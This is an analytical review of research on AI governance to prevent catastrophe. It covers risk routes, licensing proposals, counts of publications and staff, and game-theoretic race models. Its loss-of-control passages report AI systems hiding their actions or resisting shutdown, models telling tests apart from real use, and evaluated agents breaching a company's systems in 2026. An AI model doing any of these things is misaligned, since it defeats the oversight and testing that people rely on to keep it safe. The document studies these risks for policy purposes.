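# Research on AI Policy and Governance to Prevent Catastrophe: Its Growth, Its Proposals and Its Standing as Social Science

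## What does this research study?

Advanced AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use highly capable artificial intelligence. This definition is shortened from one in *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a wide literature review by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. Political scientists, lawyers, economists and policy researchers have worked in the field since the mid-2010s, and much of their work is about how institutions could keep highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe.

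In this research, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, though the threshold varies from study to study. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A policy instrument is any tool for changing behaviour, such as a licence, a disclosure duty or a treaty.

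### Routes to catastrophe

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an early research agenda from Oxford, lists four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a slow erosion of values as competitors sacrifice what they care about to keep up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes the first three but has misuse instead of the erosion of values. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of the present course, which is a stronger view than many in the field hold.

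Loss of control is the route most particular to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown, and that tend to do so. Someone would also have to deploy them where they had the access to do harm. The tendency could come from a human instruction, but the more common worry is misalignment, meaning that a system has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Training can produce misalignment by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored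 it and went to the old spot. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The Safety Report's contributors, working from evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time could not bring about such a scenario. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system. The agents did not stay out of control, so the event does not meet the Safety Report's definition, and the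 panel does not predict a severe case. The panel's three conditions are also the same as the Safety Report's three factors, and Bengio helps to lead both groups, so the two assessments share one framework. Still, the incident provides evidence on propensity from outside laboratory tests, which had produced most of the earlier evidence.

In misuse scenarios, people cause a catastrophe with AI's help, especially through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The main question is how much good instructions would help someone without a laboratory or a trained team. Maas notes that the Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons programmes, and that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, ran into serious trouble even though some techniques were in the open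 scientific literature, which suggests that tacit knowledge and organisation matter a great deal. The argument leaves open whether an AI system could substitute for either. Access to models is also important for governance, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

AI could lead to war between great powers even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted. Dafoe describes how a rival might attack early if AI seemed likely to give one state a first-strike advantage or a lasting lead. AI might also speed up a crisis beyond what humans can manage, and the states might then stumble into a war that neither wanted. A race to build the technology also increases the danger of losing control of it, because safety work takes time that a racing developer may not feel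 able to spend. Barnett and Scher ask whether security at AI projects could be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch the work and sabotage it, since a balance of mutual threats would need both.

The fourth route is a lasting concentration of power. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, as soldiers, officials or informers. Advanced surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could reduce that need, and Dafoe fears that power would shift permanently from publics to leaders. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the Safety Report, Bengio complained that such questions get less attention than they deserve, and he included monopolies and politicians who use AI against their opponents. This route also complicates the other three, because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. In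 their own ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, Barnett and Scher give a US government project to build advanced AI first a low risk of misuse, because few people would control the technology, but a high risk of war and of a bad lock-in.

Dafoe uses economics to explain why these risks are a matter for social science. He treats them as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and these harms would cross borders and generations. A firm or state that weighs only its own gains will therefore take more risk than the world as a whole would choose. He concludes that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks, and that without them perhaps only "a technical miracle" would be enough. The first claim is standard theory, but the second is a conjecture about how hard the technical problem is. A reader who expects engineers to solve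 that problem in the normal course of business has less reason to care about the field.

### Where the field stops and its neighbours begin

Maas's full definition covers governance systems at every level, from local to global, and both existing and future AI. It also gives the field a purpose, which is to help the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future". This is not unusual, since public health has a purpose too, but it means that the field includes both advocacy and research.

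The field closest to AI governance research is technical AI safety, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems through their design, training and testing. Dafoe distinguishes the two by saying that safety concerns how people build AI, while governance concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a typical technical proposal from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). A human who cannot judge an AI system's answer directly watches the system defend it against a second system, then decides which one won the debate. A governance researcher would instead ask who could require a company to use this method, and how an outsider would know that it had.

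That last question needs engineers too. Reuel and colleagues' *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this overlap "technical AI governance", meaning technical analysis and tools that support governance, such as mechanisms for enforcing a rule. Technical and governance researchers still use some terms differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "verification" means assessing whether a system works as specified, while in governance research it usually means ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreement, as arms inspectors do.

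General AI regulation covers ordinary AI products, and the European Union's AI Act contains both rules of this kind and rules that this field studies. Article 50 sets transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Articles 53 and 55 set separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) dates these duties from August 2025, and some of them concern risks of large-scale harm. Only these developer duties fall squarely within the field.

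AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and present harms such as discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known 2018 study, for example, found that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Researchers disagree about whether to separate AI ethics from research on preventing catastrophe, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover both present and catastrophic harms.

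### Three kinds of work, and one question followed through them

Maas sorts the literature by purpose. Problem-clarifying work tries to establish what the challenge is. Option-identifying work maps who could address it and how. Prescriptive work recommends a course of action. All three kinds of work deal with whether governments should license frontier developers, so that a firm needs permission before it trains or releases a model.

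Problem-clarifying work covers what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which interventions make sense. Some are technical (what AI will be able to do, and when), some concern deployment (who will build it), and some concern governance (what laws and attitudes already exist). Researchers also look for indirect lessons in history and in formal models. A licensing scheme depends on several of these parameters at once. It is easier to run if there are few developers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits their number. But the regulator also needs to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and it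 finds that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A licence based on such tests is therefore not reliable evidence that a model is safe.

Maas uses three terms for the second kind of work. Key actors are those whose decisions strongly affect how advanced AI turns out. Levers are the tools an actor can use. Pathways are the ways other people can get an actor to use a lever well. In the licensing case, the actor is a legislature, which can create a licensing regime, or the agency it gives the job to. Developers also have levers, such as the safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

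*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the US regulators of aviation, food and drugs, and nuclear power as models for licensing AI. The aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and the manufacture of copies in separate steps, while the drug regulator follows a product through several stages of development. The paper concludes that a general approval scheme for AI would survive constitutional challenge in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the think tank RAND, Jason Matheny, spoke in favor of licensing before the US Senate, and that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in a legislative framework.

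The research also proposes policies. Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sets out the case for licences at two possible stages. A licence to deploy a model would resemble those in other high-risk industries, but it may come too late, because someone can steal or leak a model before its release. A licence to develop a model may therefore be a useful complement. The conditions could include security against theft, registers of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper also gives the main objection, that such duties could burden developers out of proportion to the risks of the systems that existed in 2023. *Certified Safe* goes into more detail, on the ground that nobody had yet published a full scheme together with an assessment of its feasibility. Other work focuses more on the difficulties. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites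 two examples, a law review article by Guha and colleagues on whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible, and a paper by Daniel Carpenter on the pitfalls of approval regulation.

Licensing thus appears twice in Maas's review, as a lever and as a proposal. The division helps separate claims that a reader might not accept together. Someone can accept that legislatures are able to license developers but deny that they should, or accept the proposal's logic but reject the account of risk it depends on. In practice, single papers mix all three kinds of work, so readers have to separate the claims themselves.

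Any licensing law must also define who needs a licence, and the field has not agreed on its terms. Maas's companion review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It identifies three approaches to defining "frontier AI" alone. The first sets a threshold for compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, above which a legal duty applies. The second compares a model with the best existing ones, so the line moves with every release and a dangerous model can later fall outside the law. The third names particular dangerous capabilities, which is closest to the actual concern but requires tests that can detect them in advance. Maas uses an older case to show how thresholds become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per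 second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

### How much belongs to the literature

Maas deliberately defines the field broadly. Work counts if it deals explicitly with governing future advanced AI, or if it deals with today's AI and at least some of its authors care about the implications for later systems. Maas also includes research on today's AI whose authors had no such concern, and even studies of other technologies, as long as people in the field could draw lessons from them. A history of nuclear inspections can therefore qualify. The review covers grey literature (reports, preprints and policy briefs published outside peer-reviewed journals and books) and more informal writing, such as web forum posts.

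Even so, Maas estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, and probably less. This figure is a personal judgement, not a count. The review falls short partly because a significant share of the important work was unpublished, which also prevents outsiders from checking it or building on it. The generous rule, by contrast, makes the literature look large by including scholars who may never have heard of the field. Any estimate of the literature's size therefore depends heavily on whether one keeps the rule or tightens it.

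### Five tests of an established literature

Scholars disagree about when a body of research has become established. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any recognisably cohesive community of researchers as a discipline, but note that some readers would require a discipline to have its own academic departments. The first standard is very easy to meet, and the second depends only on how universities organise themselves. The five tests below fall between the two. They were devised for this report and are not taken from the works above.

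1. Shared questions and terms. Researchers should be asking recognisably the same questions, in words that keep their meaning from one paper to the next.
2. Methods that yield checkable findings. Someone who doubts a result should be able to repeat the survey, rework the model or go back to the case, and might find that the result was wrong.
3. Outlets with outside review. There should be journals, book publishers or conferences where reviewers with no stake in the work can turn it down.
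4. Posts and training. The field should have jobs, courses and doctoral places that would survive the departure of any one funder.
5. Use by scholars beyond the founding circle. People who neither trained at the early centres nor took money from the same sources should cite the work, test it and argue with it.

A literature can pass some of these tests and fail others. Funders can create posts much faster than researchers can produce checkable findings, and researchers may use good methods for years before a journal exists to publish the results. The second test matters most to anyone who wants to base a law on the research. The fifth is probably the hardest to pass by effort alone, because it depends on what other people find worth their time.

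## How has the literature grown, and how large is it?

The terms used in this research are older than the research. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, introduced "existential risk" in a 2002 paper that mentioned AI only in passing. He then led the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited the book that brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of AI, reached a much wider audience. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found that Bostrom's book has more citations than the other prominent works they compared.

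Governance became a subject of its own a few years later. Dafoe finished a first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018. Before the release, he said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that "almost a dozen" people at the Oxford institute had come together as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He already thought of the subject as social science. In the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he wrote that the work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* still called the field "in its infancy and rapidly developing".

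### The surge of 2023 and after

Growth sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 45 organisations that do non-technical work on AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. Twenty of them were founded in 2023 or later. Much of the work in the previous section was also published in 2023, including *Frontier AI Regulation* and both of Maas's reviews.

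Governments became involved at the same time. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched an AI Safety Institute to study and test for the risks of advanced AI. The United States announced its own institute that month, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026 the British government dissolved the department that housed its institute and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

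These bodies gave researchers a new employer and a new audience, but had modest budgets. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the legal research institute where Maas works, puts the American centre's budget at roughly $10 million a year. LawAI compares this with a pay package about twenty times as large that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher.

Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, before most of the boom, but GovAI, which had begun there, continued. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation, and that April it moved its British office from Oxford to London.

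### How many publications?

Jehn and colleagues systematically counted work on global catastrophic risk of every kind, not only risk from AI. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that contained "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text.

Many of these were irrelevant, because people also write about the existential risk to an industry or to a single patient. To sort them, Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. It is a standard method in bibliometrics (the measurement of a literature through counts of publications, citations and shared references). A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. If 100 documents in the set cite a work, it adds 1/100 to the link between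 any two of them, and if only two cite it, it adds 1/2. Software then grouped closely linked documents into clusters.

The researchers removed roughly half of the documents because they had no connection to the main group. They also removed documents that shared only one reference with the others, and clusters of five documents or fewer. They then read titles and abstracts, and removed a cluster if most of the researchers thought it was off topic. They also dropped three small clusters with very few relevant documents, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

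The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output dipped in 2020, when publications on pandemics rose and those on every other topic stalled or fell, perhaps because researchers had turned to COVID-19. The yearly counts still include some irrelevant documents, so they are less certain than the trend. An older, hand-sorted dataset shows the same trend. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications. About three quarters of all authors are men.

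AI is one of the main clusters and is usually the focus of about a quarter of each year's publications. For 2023, that would be fewer than 40 of 150 documents, and even these include papers on the moral status of digital minds, on technical safety and on why the worry is overblown.

Another cluster is called "Governance", but its most common topic is geoengineering, especially proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. AI governance has no cluster of its own, and its papers are scattered across several. A model of teams racing to build AI is in the AI cluster, a proposed peace treaty to keep states from using superintelligent AI in war is under Governance, and an economic model by Acemoglu and Lensman of how to regulate transformative technologies is under risk management. Nindler's 2019 article on whether the United Nations could help manage AI is in no cluster,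 and Jehn and colleagues found it only when they went through the discarded documents by hand.

People who work on the same problem and read each other's work usually cite some of the same publications. The scatter therefore suggests that AI governance was not yet a distinct literature in mid-2024, at least among publications that use one of the two search terms. Jehn and colleagues conclude that research on global catastrophic risk is "firmly established as a research field", but they base this on the volume and range of the whole field, from food security to engineered viruses, so their conclusion should not be extended to AI governance alone.

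The search terms are the weak point, because a search for "existential risk" finds papers that discuss the idea but misses papers that take it for granted and address a practical problem. Jehn and colleagues cite their own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which mentions neither term. A paper on licensing or compute thresholds could omit them too. The search can also miss a paper that uses the terms only in its main text, if OpenAlex does not have that text.

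Work outside academic publishing is a larger gap. OpenAlex does not cover forum posts, blogs or newspaper articles, and Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect AI safety research that found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic channels. The search probably also misses a lot of governance research, because so much of it is grey literature. LawAI, an institute with fewer than 30 staff, reports more than 30 publications for 2025, some of them short commentaries. That is close to the number of AI documents the search found worldwide for 2023.

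A broad search produces a very different figure. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, searched the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, in October 2024. They found over 220,000 studies on AI, of which about 6,000 also mentioned governance or regulation. "Regulation" is a common word in biology and psychology too, so the 6,000 probably include many studies that are not about law or policy. When they narrowed the search to the kinds of AI system that the EU's AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, they got 1,048 results and rejected 490 of them as barely relevant. Removing duplicates left 510 studies.

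Education was the largest topic among these, with 186 studies. Kim and colleagues searched by type of system, such as software for hiring or policing, and not for the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, so their 510 studies may hardly overlap with the 40 or so documents on AI that Jehn and colleagues found for 2023. Neither number measures the size of the literature on preventing an AI catastrophe, because the first mostly counts studies on other topics and the second leaves out most of what think tanks write.

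### How many people?

McAleese estimated staff numbers instead of counting publications. In 2022 he estimated that the equivalent of about 100 people worked full-time on the non-technical side of AI safety and 300 on the technical side. By 2025 his estimates were 500 for the non-technical side and 600 for the technical side. For each organisation he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess.

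His post exists in two versions. One lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff. The other gives 49 organisations and 500 staff in its text, though its table still adds up to 45 and 489. The difference is too small to matter, but only the second version gives a growth rate for the non-technical side.

Many of the 489 people do not do research for a living. Groups that McAleese labels as advocacy employ 79 of them, including 20 at Pause AI and 18 at The Future Society. Another 85 work for governments, with 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 10 at the American centre. Advocacy and government staff make up about a third of the total. Another 15 people work at Open Philanthropy, a funder.

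That leaves about 310 people, mostly at research institutes, think tanks and AI companies, but some of them are managers or office staff. McAleese's figure of 40 for GovAI, for example, matches its full-time staff at the end of 2025, when its research team had 17 members. Some officials and campaigners do publish research, though. The number of people at these organisations who regularly contribute to the literature is probably in the low hundreds.

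Readers of the post objected that the figures were too high in some places and too low in others. One reader works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which has 25 staff in the table, and thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing highly advanced AI. A technical researcher argued that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name. McAleese agreed with the first point and asked for the names of missing organisations. Another reader thought dozens were missing. LawAI is not in the table, although it had 20 staff at the start of 2025 and 28 at the end. The table also includes no policy staff at Anthropic, but ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

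The most far-reaching objection came from a reader who wrote, without giving a number or examples, that social science now has a "gigantic" literature on AI governance and on policies to prevent existential risk. The 6,000 studies in the Web of Science support the claim somewhat if "AI governance" covers any journal article about rules for AI. Neither publication count shows a gigantic literature on catastrophic risk, though the counts weren't designed to find one. McAleese himself had made a milder version of the point in the 2024 forum thread *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, where he suspected that academic work on AI safety had grown faster than the new organisations he was counting.

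He also offers a measure that does not depend on a list of organisations. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profile rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. This count includes academics whom the staff count misses, but because researchers choose their own labels, it may also include people who study hospital software or corporate compliance. Some of the rise may come from established scholars who relabelled their existing work once the phrase became popular.

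### How fast is it growing?

These counts cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as compound yearly growth rates. Staff numbers, for instance, grew fivefold in three years, or about 71% a year, since the cube root of 5 is about 1.71.

| What was counted | Period | First count | Last count | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on global catastrophic risk (Jehn and colleagues) | 2010–2023 | 10 | 150 | 23% |
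| Non-technical AI safety staff (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 45 | 300 | 88% |
| Non-technical AI safety staff, McAleese's fitted line | 2010–2025 | not given | not given | about 30% |

A literature growing 23% a year doubles in a little over three years, and a workforce growing 71% a year doubles in about 16 months. The field probably began growing rapidly after 2022, but the four growth rates are not enough by themselves to show this. None of them measures the growth of publications on AI governance, and the 23% rate covers all catastrophic risks and stops in 2023, so it includes little of the period of rapid growth.

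McAleese's two rates for staff also differ widely, because he assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff. His count therefore gives GovAI 40 people in every year since 2018, although Dafoe's group had about a dozen that year. A reader who remembered 2015 said that the post's figure for technical staff in that year was much too high, and McAleese agreed that this assumption was the cause.

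The same assumption affects the non-technical side. The organisations in his table that already existed in 2022 have 294 staff in total, nearly three times his estimate of 100 at the time. Growth from 294 to 489 is only 18% a year, which is too low because it leaves out all growth inside existing organisations. The 71% is probably too high, since McAleese's newer lists include organisations he had not counted before, so some of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search. The true rate for 2022 to 2025 is likely to be between the two.

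McAleese's figure of 30% a year is harder to defend. He says that a straight line fits the non-technical data well, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time and no single rate describes it. The figure may come from compound growth between 10 people in 2010 and 489 in 2025, which it matches. The only organisation in the table that existed in 2010 is DeepMind, listed with ten governance staff, but it was founded that year and is unlikely to have had that many then. A smaller starting number would give a higher rate.

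### Demand in 2026

The newest figures are self-reported by individual organisations. GovAI grew from around 30 to 40 full-time staff during 2025, an increase of about a third, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. It plans to enlarge that team by another 25% to 50% in 2026. LawAI grew by 40% in 2025 and wants to add 50% to its staff of 28 in 2026. Both organisations' overall growth rates for 2025 are well below 71%, though figures from two established institutes would miss any growth from new organisations.

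The number of people who want to enter the field has grown much faster. Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, which is more than 200 for each place. LawAI's rose from 638 to 6,089. Applying takes little effort, and GovAI ran three rounds in 2025, up from two in 2024, so serious interest has grown less than applications have. Application numbers also don't measure demand for the research.

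The evidence of demand for this research is thinner. In 2023 Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* reported high demand for concrete policy proposals and very few people able to write them. GovAI says its researchers received a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, both from AI companies drafting safety policies and from government bodies, and it expects demand to keep growing in 2026. LawAI also sees "significant demand" for legal analysis. Neither organisation gives a count of requests, and both depend on donors, which gives them a reason to report high demand. Still, both had named roles in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so at least one public body asked for their help.

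Training has expanded along with interest in the field. By one rough estimate from April 2026, 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy work, and several hundred people finish them each year. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. If the other programmes did as well, they would add a few hundred people a year to a field that had about 500 staff in 2025.

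## What do formal models of races and growth show?

In a formal model, researchers write their assumptions as equations and derive what follows. Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the result, but the mathematics cannot show that the assumptions are true. A model's usefulness for policy therefore depends on which assumption produces its result and whether the result still holds when that assumption changes.

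The best-known model in this literature comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how much care teams would take in a race to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared five years before Dafoe's research agenda, and a journal version followed in 2016.

### A race with one winner

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

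A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

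Suppose all capabilities are public, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s. The second team gets 1 − e if that AI works, where e is enmity, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The second team will hold back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1.

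When enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two teams' randomly drawn capabilities split the range into three parts that are equal on average, so the average lead is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams there are six parts, so the average lead falls to 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 5/6. Extra teams increase the danger here because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

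The paper also has formulas for the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know any team's capability, even their own. The formulas give the following results.

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
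| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to pick one level of safety for every possible race. Because its rivals could be anywhere in the range, a small cut in safety would improve its chance of winning only slightly, so it does not cut very far. When two teams know they are close, they also know that a small cut could decide the race, so each undercuts the other until little safety is left.

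With enmity at 0.5, though, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks whenever that capability is low, even if its rivals are weaker still. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that complete ignorance was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Developers can now compare a rival's model with their own as soon as the rival releases it, so the cases in which teams have some knowledge are probably more relevant.

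Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a similar race between states for a dangerous military technology. When capabilities are revealed in their model, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover a narrow one drastically reduce safety to win. They found that public information is still usually less risky than private information, and that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case, because the highest score always wins, and this may explain part of the difference between the two results.

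Another strong assumption is that a disaster hurts every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that each team then gets a payoff of 0. The model also has each team choose only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same.

The 2013 paper uses no data, and its percentages are not forecasts. The top of the capability range is arbitrary, and doubling it cuts the risk for two teams with public capabilities from 67% to 42%. Even the finding that extra teams increase the risk does not always hold. With private knowledge, enmity at 0.5 and a capability range of 0 to 5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. The finding on enmity is more robust, since less enmity does not increase the risk in any of the three cases.

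### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which two states learn about a technology over many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing the race gives −e, and winning gives 0. Enmity, e, is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

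Safety research makes such a race safer if the states' behaviour stays the same, but a safer technology is also more tempting to deploy early. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version (full power) carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states would deploy at full power once they were level. Below 17%, they deploy at full power at every stage. Research that reduced the risk from full-power deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Once the risk is so low that both states always deploy at full power, any further reduction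 makes a disaster less likely, because the states can't respond by deploying more aggressively.

This result depends most on the assumptions that states can wait for better knowledge and that they care enough about a disaster to do so while the risk is high. At higher enmity they take large risks anyway, and safety research is less likely to backfire. Stafford and colleagues also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so their figures describe a best case. They show, partly with proofs and partly with numerical examples, that the main results hold in several other versions of the model, such as those with a disaster that harms only the state that causes it, a technology that never becomes fully safe, or more than two racers. Research proceeds at a fixed speed in all these versions, so no state can try harder to catch up.

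The draft has no data on how much safety research changes deployment decisions, and the 17% and 20% come from illustrative parameters, so it does not show that safety research is harmful. The model does give a reason to ask what a developer will do with a new safety technique, and whether any rule stops the developer from using it to release a more dangerous system sooner.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, as in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a close race is often more dangerous than one with a clear leader. The exception, their other main result, arises when enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a decent chance of winning. The laggard then gambles on deploying it immediately. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then get equal performance from a version it understood better. A laggard with no real chance of winning does not gamble.

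Summaries can easily omit these conditions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, credits this one with showing that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, but that is true only for some values of enmity and capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has since given some support to the other half of the result, finding that those who were behind made riskier choices. An idealised race can show that the mechanism is plausible, but AI companies and governments have much more at stake and many more options. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one possible remedy, a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a risky technology.

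### When would rivals stop?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a terrible risk would not frighten everyone into slowing down, contrary to a common hope. In standard investment theory, waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more harmful. In this model, however, the winner gains so much that the fear of coming second cancels the value of waiting, and the players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe.

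Other researchers reject the assumption behind this result that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not, because people overestimate the gains from racing and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

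Two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh help to explain why the answers differ. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that stops continues to earn from what it has already built, but each advance of the frontier carries some risk of a disaster that ends all profits.

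A firm in this model compares the percentage gain in profits from another step with that step's risk of disaster. If a step adds 3% to profits and carries a 2% risk, the firm continues. Once the gain drops below 2%, the firm prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. If both firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond this point. A firm is willing to stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

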